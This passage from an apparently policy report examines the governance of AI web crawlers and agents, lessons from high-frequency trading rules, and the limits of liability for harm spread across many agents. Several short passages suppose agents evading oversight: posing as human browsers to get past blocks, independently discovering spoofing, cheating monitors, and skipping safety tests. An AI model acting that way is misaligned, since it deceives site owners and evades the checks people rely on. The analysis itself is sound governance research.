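In the Cournot experiment, a written ban without penalties changed almost nothing. Robots.txt worked better with several large AI companies, perhaps because they had publicly promised to respect it and anyone with a website can check whether they do. People who run scrapers anonymously have made no such promise and have no reputation to protect.

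### Load without visitors

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth for image and video downloads had grown 50% since January 2024. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores close to them. Crawlers also read obscure pages, which its main data centres must supply.

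On the 36 websites in the Duke dataset, bots that identified themselves made 42% of visits and downloaded 27% of the data. Bots' true shares were probably higher, because disguised bots would count as ordinary visitors.

Websites used to tolerate the load from crawlers because search engines sent them readers. According to Cloudflare figures that Chowdhury collected, Anthropic's crawlers fetched about 38,000 pages in July 2025 for every visitor its products sent to a site. A year later the ratio was below 2,000, compared with about five for Google. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in high ratios. Visits from mobile apps also often go uncounted, though that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

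### From a request to a price

To charge a crawler, a site has to know whose crawler it is. Under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth, the crawler's owner publishes a public key on its own website. The crawler signs each request with the matching private key, which the owner keeps secret. The server looks up the public key and checks the signature, which nobody without the private key could have produced. An IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026.

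Cloudflare can act on the result because a visitor's request reaches its network before reaching the customer's site. Its servers can return a stored copy of the page, pass the request on, or refuse it. A refused request puts no load on the site's own server.

In July 2025 Cloudflare began a private trial of a payment system called Pay Per Crawl. A site owner can allow, charge or block each identified crawler. A crawler that has to pay receives the price with the error code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web's protocol had reserved decades earlier for future use. The crawler can then repeat the request with a message accepting the price, or it can state in its first request the most it will pay. Cloudflare delivers the page and handles the payment.

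Later updates in Cloudflare's *Changelog* require the crawler to sign its payment offer along with the request, so nobody can alter the price in transit. Verified crawlers can also download a list of sites that charge, so they don't have to find out through refused requests. Robots.txt is always free, and site owners can exempt other pages from charges.

Chowdhury uses 0.2 cents per page as an example price. At that rate, a crawler would pay $20 for ten thousand pages and $2 million for a billion. A Pigouvian fee would match the cost of the load, but this price need not, because the site sets it to earn money.

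### The September deadline

On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare replaced its single switch for blocking AI bots with three controls, which Lee and Becker describe in *Your site, your rules*. Search covers crawlers that index pages to answer later questions, Training covers crawlers that collect material to train AI models, and Agent covers programs that act for a person in real time.

Googlebot did not fit into one category because Google uses it for both search and AI. Blocking it is rarely practical for site owners. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), Cloudflare's one-year report on its policy, put Google's share of referral traffic at about 88%. Cloudflare wanted companies to run separate crawlers for separate purposes. It announced that from 15 September, a site that blocked crawling for AI training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot,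 even for search.

In August, Cloudflare introduced Bot Preference Sync, which writes a site's robots.txt from the settings in its Cloudflare account. Before that, the file and the settings could contradict each other. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to Cloudflare, some crawlers used the contradiction as a reason to ignore the file or try to get around the block.

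By the deadline, Cloudflare had softened its plan. It launched a setting that refuses training but still lets a mixed crawler in for search if Cloudflare labels its operator "Accountable". An operator has to meet four conditions, or commit to meeting them by a deadline:

- a way for sites to opt out of training;
- a way to opt out of AI summaries;
- page-by-page information about how it uses a site's content;
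- a public assurance that opting out of training won't lower a site's search ranking.

Google, Apple and Microsoft all received the label without splitting their crawlers.

Google gave up fairly little, because it had let sites refuse Gemini training since 2023 by naming Google-Extended in robots.txt. Google recognises that name, but no crawler visits under it. A separate Google setting controls whether a site appears in AI-generated search features. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, Google planned to add page-by-page reports within weeks. Apple's reports were due in 2027, and Microsoft aimed to recognise a no-training request in robots.txt by early 2027.

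The original threat was hard to carry out because it would have hurt the sites it was meant to protect. Cloudflare reported that fewer than 1% of site owners block search crawlers, while 17% restrict training. The compromise still has a practical effect because Cloudflare now tells Google and Apple that many owners refuse training, and those owners don't need to know which names to put in the file.

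Cloudflare also loosened its rules for some sites. In July 2025 it had blocked training crawlers by default on all new domains. Since September, its recommended settings have disallowed training on sites with advertising but allowed search, training and agents on all other sites.

### How much do crawlers pay?

Cloudflare has published many figures about crawling but few about payment. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but they don't report how many crawlers pay through Cloudflare or how much they pay. Those agreements are mostly individual deals, and the count begins two years before Pay Per Crawl, so it is weak evidence of whether charging per page works.

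*Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) describes lump-sum licences as a good fit when both the publisher and the AI company are large. Small sites have more to gain from automatic prices because they cannot negotiate with every AI company. But AI companies can more easily do without a small site's pages.

In July 2026, Cloudflare began replacing Pay Per Crawl with Pay Per Use, which pays a site when its content appears in an AI system's answer. Cloudflare considers the number of fetches a poor measure of value. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* names only two partners, Ceramic.ai and You.com, and neither is among the largest AI companies.

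The new price may reward useful writing better, but it is a worse way to charge crawlers for the load they put on websites. A crawler could fetch ten thousand pages and pay only for the one used in an answer. Cloudflare can count fetches on its own network, but it has to rely on the AI company or some form of audit to learn what went into an answer.

### Disguised crawlers

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of using undeclared names and a changing set of networks to fetch pages from sites that had banned its crawler. Perplexity argued that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page to answer a user's question is not crawling.

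Signatures would let an honest operator prove that a request was not its own. But a scraper can leave its requests unsigned and pose as an ordinary browser, and it has more reason to do so when identified crawlers must pay.

Getting caught can hurt a well-known company. Cloudflare can withdraw a bot's "Verified" status on every site Cloudflare serves, which Lee and Becker call "a deterrent with teeth". An anonymous scraper has little to lose, since it can drop one identity and start again under another, much as a principal can escape a cap by adding accounts.

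### Agents that fetch for one person

An agent that opens a page at its user's request resembles a browser more than a training crawler. Such visits grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to network data cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these visits. Rijo reports that OpenAI withdrew its promise to follow the file for user-triggered visits in December 2025, while Anthropic promised in February 2026 that all three of its bots would follow it.

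An agent's visit costs an ad-funded site as much as a reader's visit but earns it nothing, because no person sees the ads. Cloudflare's recommended settings therefore block agents on pages with ads. The agent's user could open the same page in a browser and may see no reason for the block, so a loyal agent has an incentive to pose as a person.

US law on this is unsettled. One retailer won a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent that operated inside its customers' accounts, partly because the developer chose not to have the agent identify itself. A federal appeals court vacated the injunction in August 2026.

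Chowdhury proposes that users' agents carry a signed token showing, for example, that the user has a subscription, without revealing who the user is. The site could then admit the agent on the same terms as the user. Cloudflare is also pursuing payment, and in August 2026 it announced wallets and optional identities for agents. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, describes this as extending paid access from crawlers to any caller and any resource.

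### One company's defaults

Few site owners change their default settings. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Between 0.7% and 3.8% of sites opted out of AI training, depending on the country. The opt-out appeared on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites when the platform set it by default, but on at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. Platform and hosting defaults produced 78% of opt-outs among the Czech sites studied and 71% among the Slovak ones.

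Cloudflare's choice of default could therefore affect far more sites than any campaign to persuade their owners. The company also decides which bots count as search, training or agents, which operators are Accountable, and which lose Verified status. It publishes the most widely used statistics on the problem, sells the remedy and handles the payments. Weiss and colleagues found that nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also its customers. Cloudflare's incentives will not always match those of the sites, although a site can change its settings or leave.

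Lee and Becker also acknowledge that trust based on identity might not extend to people who can't safely reveal who they are. Reading the web anonymously becomes harder as more websites reserve access for known visitors.

Sites do not have to rely on Cloudflare for enforcement. Chowdhury built a prototype that lets any site check signatures, purposes and payments on its own server. It is about 600 lines of code and adds less than a millisecond per request. A site that runs its own checks would still have to handle the requests it refuses, and it could not see how a bot behaves on other sites, as Cloudflare can.

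### Archives and researchers

Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 domains, in a study Chowdhury summarises, and found that robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers grew within a year from almost none to covering more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. They warned that publishers reacting to commercial crawlers were also shutting out archives and academics.

Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies much of the web and gives the copies away. AI companies train on its data, and researchers use it to study the web. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that opted out by naming crawlers, the share that blocked Common Crawl's crawler ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. These blocks distort research on blocking, because lists of sites built from Common Crawl leave out many of the sites that block it. In Slovakia, where Lawenda could compare such a list with the full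 domain registry, the list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

Large AI companies can buy licences to replace what they lose, but most archives and university groups can't. Cloudflare's July classification has eleven categories of bot behaviour but none for archiving or academic research. Chowdhury's proposed file has a category for each, so a site could charge for training and still let an archive in free. Site owners would have to trust a crawler's declaration, since a signature proves who made it but not that it is true.

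### Faster than law, but with less reach

European law gives robots.txt some force that it lacks by itself. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has opted out "by machine-readable means". Since August 2025, the AI Act of 2024 has required providers of general-purpose AI models to respect those opt-outs.

Cloudflare announced its new rules, negotiated with the largest operators, revised the rules and put them into effect in eleven weeks. Because it moved quickly, it could drop the plan to block Googlebot before any site lost its place in search results. But it settled the terms in private talks with the companies it was regulating, and site owners had no formal vote.

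Cloudflare's rules cover only the sites it serves and stop working once a page has left its network. Cloudflare can't see whether a company trains on a page it fetched for search. The EU's duty applies to providers wherever a site is hosted, and the AI Act also requires them to publish a summary of their training data. But the duty depends on rightsholders making a choice, and Lawenda's figures show that a platform often makes it for them.

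Market power also limits what a platform can demand. Google could decline to split its crawler because websites need the visitors it sends more than they need to keep its AI out. A competition authority could order the split for every site in its jurisdiction, including those that have never used Cloudflare, but defending the order in court might take years.

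## What did rules for high-speed trading algorithms achieve?

Cloudflare has been sorting and charging crawlers for little more than a year. The record is longer in financial markets, where regulators and exchanges wrote a series of rules for fast software after 2010. A high-frequency trading firm runs programs that react to news within millionths of a second, and each program works only for its firm's profit. The programs are far simpler than language models, but they are loyal agents, and the rules for them were institutional remedies.

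### How a fast firm picks off a stale quote

A market maker is a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between its two prices, called the spread. Suppose a share is worth $100.00, and a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at $100.01 or buy 1,000 at $99.99. Each ordinary investor who accepts either offer in full earns the firm one cent a share, or $10.

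Then the price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, and every firm's software calculates that the share is now worth $100.11. The offer at $100.01 is out of date, or stale. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel it, and at the same moment nine rival programs send orders to buy. The exchange processes the ten messages one at a time, in an order decided by luck. Nine times in ten a rival comes first and takes $100 from the market maker, even though the market maker saw the news just as early.

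If one such jump happens for every ten ordinary trades, the market maker earns $100 from investors between jumps and loses an average of $90 at each jump, leaving $10. Each rival has a one in ten chance of winning $100, which is also worth $10. At this spread, quoting prices is as attractive as picking off other firms' quotes, which traders call sniping, and investors pay for both. Without sniping, competition could narrow the spread.

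Now suppose a faster connection costs a firm $5 per jump. A firm that buys it alone wins every race and makes $95. A firm that goes without while the others have it makes nothing. All ten therefore buy it, are equally fast again, and make $5 each instead of $10. This is a strict social dilemma, like the one in the ten-agent game.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame this race on the design of the exchange. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at a single price. A firm 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news broke in the last 10 of the interval's 100,000 microseconds, or one time in 10,000. If a stale offer remained, the nine rivals would have to outbid one another for it, pushing the price towards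 $100.11 and giving the market maker most of the gain.

### Measuring the race

Ordinary market data show the order that won a race but not the ones that lost, because a failed order never changes the list of available prices. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) identified the losing orders from messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, which they obtained through a request under a UK financial services law. The data covered the 350 largest UK companies for nine weeks in autumn 2015. They contained about 2.2 billion messages, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

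A typical share among the largest 100 had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner usually beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races the exchange processed the winner's message first even though it had arrived slightly later. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth only about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these races cost other traders about 0.005% of what they trade, or 50 pence on £10,000, and that removing the races would cut the cost of immediate trades by 17%. Across share markets worldwide, they put the cost of the races at about $5 billion a year. That figure is extrapolated from one exchange in one autumn, and investors would get the full 17% saving only if market makers passed all of it on.

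No major exchange has adopted the proposal for its main market. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, then switched to continuous trading. One reason may be that exchanges profit from the race by selling priority to their users, so they have little reason to make priority worthless. In a talk described by a16z crypto, the research arm of an investment firm, Budish discussed how modern exchanges earn money from selling data and speed, and how this affects their willingness to change the design.

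### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, a US fund company decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program whose only instruction was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had once taken more than five hours to make a sale of this size, using several methods that also considered price and time.

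High-frequency firms were among the first buyers, and they soon resold to one another and to others. Reselling raised the volume of trading without bringing in new buyers. Volume during the crash reached nearly eight times its earlier level, so a program that sold a fixed share of volume would sell nearly eight times as fast. The contract fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, and orders to buy shrank to less than 1% of that morning's level.

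The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Individual shares were still trading at extreme prices. In a joint report, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and its counterpart for futures found over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from those of moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel such trades, which involved 286 securities by the SEC's initial count.

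The selling program followed its instructions, and the trading firms' programs protected their owners, so the crash was a collective failure among loyal agents. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses records of every trade in the futures contract, including the account behind each one. It concludes that high-frequency firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price just before the price moved, so that slower traders had to trade at a worse price.

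Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an auction, so that buyers return together instead of each waiting for the others. They oppose taxes and fees because they expect fast firms to pass the cost on to the least sophisticated investors.

### Pausing and limiting prices

On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC (2010) approved rules that paused trading in a share for five minutes on every US exchange if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. These single-stock circuit breakers first covered shares in the S&P 500. In September the SEC (2010) extended them to companies in the Russell 1000 index and to some exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a share.

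An erroneous trade could set off a circuit breaker, as the law firm Cooley explains in *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. Someone who mistyped a price could halt trading in a healthy share.

The replacement, called limit-up limit-down, blocks bad trades instead of reacting to them. Computers calculate a reference price from a share's average price over the previous five minutes and set a band around it, 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands at the open and close. If the reference price is $100, a large company's shares can trade only between $95 and $105, so a mistaken sale at $60 does not go through. If the best price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

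In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, a study by SEC staff, Moise and Flaherty (2017) compared the limit up-limit down rule with the earlier circuit breakers. Under the new rule, trading pauses became significantly rarer in large companies' shares but more common in smaller ones. Cancelled trades, which the study used as a rough count of errors, did not fall overall. They fell in the first phase, but they fell equally in shares the rule did not yet cover, so the rule is unlikely to be the reason. In the second phase, when the rule covered everything, cancelled trades were more frequent than under the circuit breakers.

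The events of 24 August 2015 exposed a side effect of the rule. Other safeguards had kept nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds from trading at the New York Stock Exchange's opening. Without those prices, traders struggled to value the funds, whose prices dropped and triggered repeated pauses. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. The rule did not require market makers to return after a pause, and Eric Noll, chief executive of the broker Convergex, told an SEC committee that they often stayed out of the auctions meant to restart trading, according to *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, notes by the trade association SIFMA.

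### A safeguard that did not stop Knight Capital

In November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. Some brokers, the firms through which everyone else reaches an exchange, had been letting customers send orders straight to the market without checks. The rule requires every broker with market access to have controls "reasonably designed" to stop erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Most requirements took effect on 14 July 2011, and the rest by the end of November.

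Knight Capital handled about a tenth of US share trading. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterward. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

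On 1 August 2012, 212 customer orders reached Knight's eighth server. The server kept sending orders to the market without recording that the customer orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies and lost over $460 million. The share prices of 37 of those companies moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors paid too much or received too little.

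According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's system sent 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight also had almost no checks on orders leaving the router, although it did check orders entering it.

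Knight's software was faulty, so this was not a collective failure of loyal agents, but it did test a rule that had been in force for over a year. The rule required "reasonably designed" controls, which left each firm to judge its own, and the SEC looked closely at Knight's only after the loss. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost and, unlike a Pigouvian fee, was not based on other investors' losses. The loss probably did more than the fine to frighten other brokers into checking their code, since it pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

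### Fees and taxes on fast trading

In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began recovering its surveillance costs by charging brokers according to the number of messages they sent, counting orders and cancellations as well as trades. Kirilenko and colleagues warn against this approach. The economists Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that message traffic fell by 30% and bid-ask spreads widened by 9%.

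The stale-quote example suggests why. A market maker has to cancel and replace its quotes whenever the news changes. If each message costs money, the market maker updates its quotes less often, loses more to snipers and charges investors a wider spread to make up for it. Every extra request in the ten-agent game slowed the other agents down, but many of the extra messages on an exchange keep prices accurate, and a fee on message counts also applies to those.

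Two exchanges charged traders for high order-to-trade ratios (many orders for each completed trade) and got different results. Milan's exchange began charging in April 2012 once a trader sent more than 100 orders per trade. Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne found that spreads widened and fewer shares were on offer at the best prices. Oslo's exchange began charging in September 2012 with a lower limit of 70 orders per trade, but it did not count orders that stayed in place for more than a second or changes that improved a price or quantity. Researchers there found that trading conditions barely changed. Both results fit the idea that which orders a fee counts matters more than how low its limit is.

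Taxes on share purchases affected high-speed trading mostly as a side effect. Since August 2012, France has taxed purchases of shares in large French companies, initially at 0.2%. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that trading fell by about a tenth and that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, declined somewhat. But France taxes only the shares a buyer still holds at the end of the day, so a high-frequency firm that sells everything by evening owes nothing. A separate French levy on cancelled orders exempts market makers and applies only to firms operating in France.

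Italy began taxing share purchases in March 2013. It also added a 0.02% charge on orders changed or cancelled within half a second, once these exceed 60% of a trader's orders. A program can avoid the charge by waiting slightly longer. Economists at the Bank of Italy found that spreads widened in the taxed shares.

Trading can also move abroad. When Sweden doubled its share-trading tax in 1986, about 60% of trading in its 11 most active shares moved to London. France and Italy prevented this by taxing shares according to where the company is based, so the tax applies even to shares bought in London. This works because each company is registered in only one country. Investors can still avoid the French tax by buying contracts that track a share's price instead of the share itself.

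### Speed bumps and spoofing

A speed bump delays orders without charging for them. IEX, a US exchange that the SEC approved in June 2016, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which takes about 350 microseconds. Some prices on IEX follow the wider market automatically, and the exchange updates them without the delay. In the stale-quote example, an offer priced this way would move to the new price before any rival's order arrived. The delay is long enough because firms win races by 5 to 10 microseconds. Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, found no sign that IEX's delay had harmed the wider market.

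The effects of a delay depend on its design, though. In 2015, Canada's Alpha exchange introduced a speed bump that some market makers could avoid. Researchers found that those market makers did better, but trading costs rose on other exchanges because Alpha left them the harder trades. Aquilina and colleagues list five exchanges that proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019. The SEC rejected the proposal from Cboe's EDGA exchange in 2020.

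The ban on spoofing targets a form of deception in which a trader places large orders without meaning to complete them, waits for other programs to react to the apparent demand, and then trades the other way. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made it illegal in US futures markets to bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" before the trade happens. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, so cancellations alone are weak evidence of spoofing. In the first criminal trial, in 2015, the jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia after hearing his own programmer describe a program designed to act like a decoy. In 2020, JPMorgan paid $920 million over spoofing by its traders.

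If a language-model agent worked out the trick by itself, there may be no such programmer or instruction. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody intended it.

### From event to force

| Rule | Starting point | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breakers | Flash Crash, May 2010 | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Limit-up limit-down | Flash Crash, May 2010 | April 2013 to May 2014 | 3 to 4 years |
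| Market access rule | Proposal, January 2010 | July to November 2011 | 18 to 22 months |
| US spoofing ban | Law signed, July 2010 | July 2011 | 1 year |
| French share tax | Announcement, January 2012 | August 2012 | 7 months |

The first circuit breakers were the crudest rule and the quickest to take effect. They were officially a six-month trial, which gave regulators time to design a better rule, the limit-up limit-down plan. Exchanges filed that plan in April 2011, and the SEC approved it in May 2012. Nazareth, Citera and colleagues (2012), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*, expected it to start in February 2013, but it began two months later. The delay mattered less than it might have because the circuit breakers were already running.

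Investigators can also be slow to establish what happened. The SEC (2010) and the futures regulator published preliminary findings twelve days after the Flash Crash but needed nearly five months for the full report. In 2012 the SEC ordered the creation of a single database to track every US share order, but firms began reporting to it only in 2020.

### What exchanges have that the open web lacks

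Nobody can send an order to a stock exchange anonymously, because a trader must be a licensed member of the exchange or go through a licensed broker that is a member. A firm that loses its licence cannot return the next day under another name, as the owner of a banned web scraper can. Knight's fine was enforceable because Knight was a registered firm with capital, executives and a business to protect.

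Researchers could measure races between trading firms because the exchange had kept even the failed messages and a regulator could demand them. Each order also carries the identity of the exchange member that sent it. On the web, only signed requests come close to this, and signing is voluntary.

The same rules also apply on every exchange. On the afternoon of the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on, and orders went there instead. Circuit breakers later ended this by pausing a share on all exchanges. Common rules also let the exchanges undo thousands of bad trades on the day of the crash. By contrast, no single platform's rules cover the whole web, and no one can recall a page that a crawler has copied or an email that an agent has sent.

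Some online services are more like an exchange than the open web is. A cloud provider, payment network or marketplace that verifies its business customers knows who is behind each agent, keeps records and can suspend an account. Any of them could pause all callers when traffic jumps far beyond its recent average, as exchanges pause trading when a price moves too far from its recent average. Rival services would need an agreement to do this together, like the one the exchanges reached under pressure from the SEC.

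Even exchanges miss some misconduct. In April 2015, nearly five years after the Flash Crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who had traded through brokers from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing the same futures contract on the day of the crash and contributing to the fall, though economists disagree about how much difference he made. Kirilenko and colleagues studied records that identified the account behind every trade, but these would not show a spoofer's decoys, which are orders that never become trades.

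## Why is liability weak against harm spread over many AI agents?

Liability requires whoever harms someone to compensate them for the loss, usually after the victim sues. The fine on Knight Capital, by contrast, had no connection to what other investors lost. Liability is an institutional remedy that makes an agent's principal pay for harm to outsiders. It works well when one agent does serious damage to one victim, but badly when thousands of agents each do a little damage to thousands of people.

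### How damages deter

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) defines the best level of care as the one that minimises the sum of what an injurer spends on care and the harm it can still expect to cause. Suppose a firm's agent reorganises files for clients and sometimes deletes a stranger's data, causing a loss of $1,000.

| Precaution on each job | Cost | Chance of a deletion | Expected loss | Total |
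|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100 | $100 |
| Basic check | $30 | 2% | $20 | $50 |
| Thorough check | $70 | 1% | $10 | $80 |

Under strict liability, the firm pays for every loss its agent causes. It bears the whole total, so it chooses the basic check. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than the court's standard. If that standard is the basic check, the firm again chooses it, because doing less would expose it to $100 in expected damages.

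The firm uses the agent more often under the negligence rule than under strict liability. Under negligence, it pays only for the $30 check, so a job that earns $40 is worth taking. The job's full cost is $50 once the remaining risk is included, and the firm would turn it down under strict liability because it would have to pay all of that cost. Shavell concludes that negligence rules lead to too much of a risky activity, because courts consider how carefully people act but rarely how often they do it.

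That is a serious gap for collective failures. The ten agents on the shared service sent ordinary requests and were not careless, but the number of requests caused harm.

### Two cents each

Suppose an agent floods a public timetable service to save its principal $5, and wastes two cents' worth of time for each of 1,000 other users. If the principal had to pay for the total harm of $20, it would want the agent to stop. But nobody sues over two cents, and most of the users will never know why the service was slow.

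Damages deter properly when the amount multiplied by the chance of paying it equals the harm. If an incident does $20 of harm and only one case in a hundred leads to a judgment, damages must be $2,000. Ordinary damages of $20 would cost the principal an average of 20 cents per incident. US antitrust law, which the next section covers, triples damages, but that is enough only if at least one case in three leads to a judgment.

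Multiplying damages a hundredfold requires someone to estimate how many cases go unnoticed, and bigger awards attract more lawsuits. If awards of $2,000 raised the chance of paying to one in ten, the expected payment would be $200, and principals would keep their agents away from useful work too. Each of the 1,000 users would still receive only $2.

The principal may not have $2,000 either. If it has $300, its expected payment is at most $3, less than the $5 it saved. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. An operator could arrange this on purpose by running each agent through a separate company with little money.

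Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability as fully as possible and adding a tax only for the harm that lawsuits miss. Liability has the advantage that the state doesn't need to estimate the expected harm in advance. In the timetable example, however, lawsuits with ordinary damages cover only 20 cents of the $20, so following his advice would mean relying almost entirely on the tax to cover the other $19.80.

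### When no single agent makes the difference

A victim normally has to show that the defendant caused the loss. Suppose the shared service crashes above 60 requests, and ten agents send 10 each. If any one of them had sent nothing, the remaining 90 requests would still have crashed it. Shavell measures what an action caused by comparing the harm with and without it. By that measure, no single agent caused the crash, although together they did.

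Courts have long made an exception for two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The ten agents don't fit this exception neatly, because no agent's 10 requests could have crashed the service alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general problem as harm that results from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor for a victim to pursue.

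Liability can also fail when records are missing. Suppose one faulty request did the damage, but nobody can tell which of the ten agents sent it. Each agent has a 10% chance of being responsible. Courts traditionally require a probability above 50%, so none of the ten principals is held liable, and they can expect the same result every time. Under proportional liability, which some courts have adopted, each would pay a tenth of the loss. Over many such cases, each principal would pay roughly the cost of the damage its agent caused.

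Proportional liability requires a list of people who might have caused the harm and a rough estimate of how likely it is that each one did. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers platforms where AI agents interact with thousands of others and learn strategies from them. If an agent does harm with a tactic it learned there, nobody may be able to trace the conduct to any one person's choices, let alone estimate each person's share of the liability.

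### Ten contributors, one bill

Even when everyone agrees who took part, dividing the damages among them can remove the incentive to be careful. Suppose ten companies' agents contribute code to a shared program. Each agent can test its code for $40, and each untested contribution costs the program's users $100. Testing everything would cost $400 and prevent $1,000 in losses. But nobody can tell afterwards which contribution caused which loss. If the companies split the damages equally, a company that skips testing saves $40 and pays only $10 more in damages.

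If a court divides the loss equally, testing an agent's code costs its principal $40 and saves that principal only $10, a tenth of the $100 loss. Loyal agents therefore skip the test and every company pays $100 instead of $40, so the liability rule has created a strict social dilemma. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) points out that agents are already in this position when they check a claim or flag a risk, because doing so uses tokens, time and computing power while another agent often gets the benefit.

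Making every company liable for the full loss would restore the incentive to test, since each agent's test would save its own company $100. But if users lose $200 to faults that no test would catch, ten companies each pay $200, and the court collects $2,000.

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that this conflict is unavoidable when outsiders can see only the joint result. For each of ten companies to bear the full cost of what its agent does, its bill must rise by $1 whenever the loss rises by $1, so the ten bills together rise by $10. If the bills had to add up exactly to the loss, they could rise by only $1 in total. Making each company bear the full cost therefore means collecting more than the loss, and someone outside the group has to take the surplus. The fines in the software contract, 3 on each of the two firms for a loss of 1, also added up to more than the loss.

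Paying the surplus to the victims would worsen their incentives. Shavell notes that even full compensation removes a victim's reason to take care, and users who received ten times their loss might welcome a fault.

Holmström's problem goes away if a court can see what each agent did, because the court could then charge the whole loss to the companies whose agents skipped the test. If nine agents test and one doesn't, that agent's company pays at least $100 to save $40. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents may be better than people at monitoring other agents, although they may also find ways to cheat that people can't detect. For the shared service, a court would have to rule that sending more than 5.5 requests was careless, which would impose after the damage a cap that the service could have set beforehand.

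### Whom can a victim sue?

One company may train an agent's model, another may build the agent, a business may deploy it and a user may give it a task. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls this the "many hands problem". Ordinary agency law could make the problem worse. A principal's liability depends on how much control it has over its agent, so an operator could reduce its liability by supervising less. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

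*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes several routes that US law offers victims. They can bring a product liability claim against any company in the supply chain. They can sue a principal for negligent selection or supervision if it chose its agent badly or failed to watch it. Vicarious liability makes a principal liable for wrongs an agent commits as part of its job, but usually not for those of an independent contractor. Software has features of both a product and a service, so it isn't clear which route fits.

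According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is uncertain whether liability frameworks can deal with harm from general-purpose AI. Victims may struggle to trace the harm to a design choice, partly because companies don't publish full details of how they manage risks. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty.

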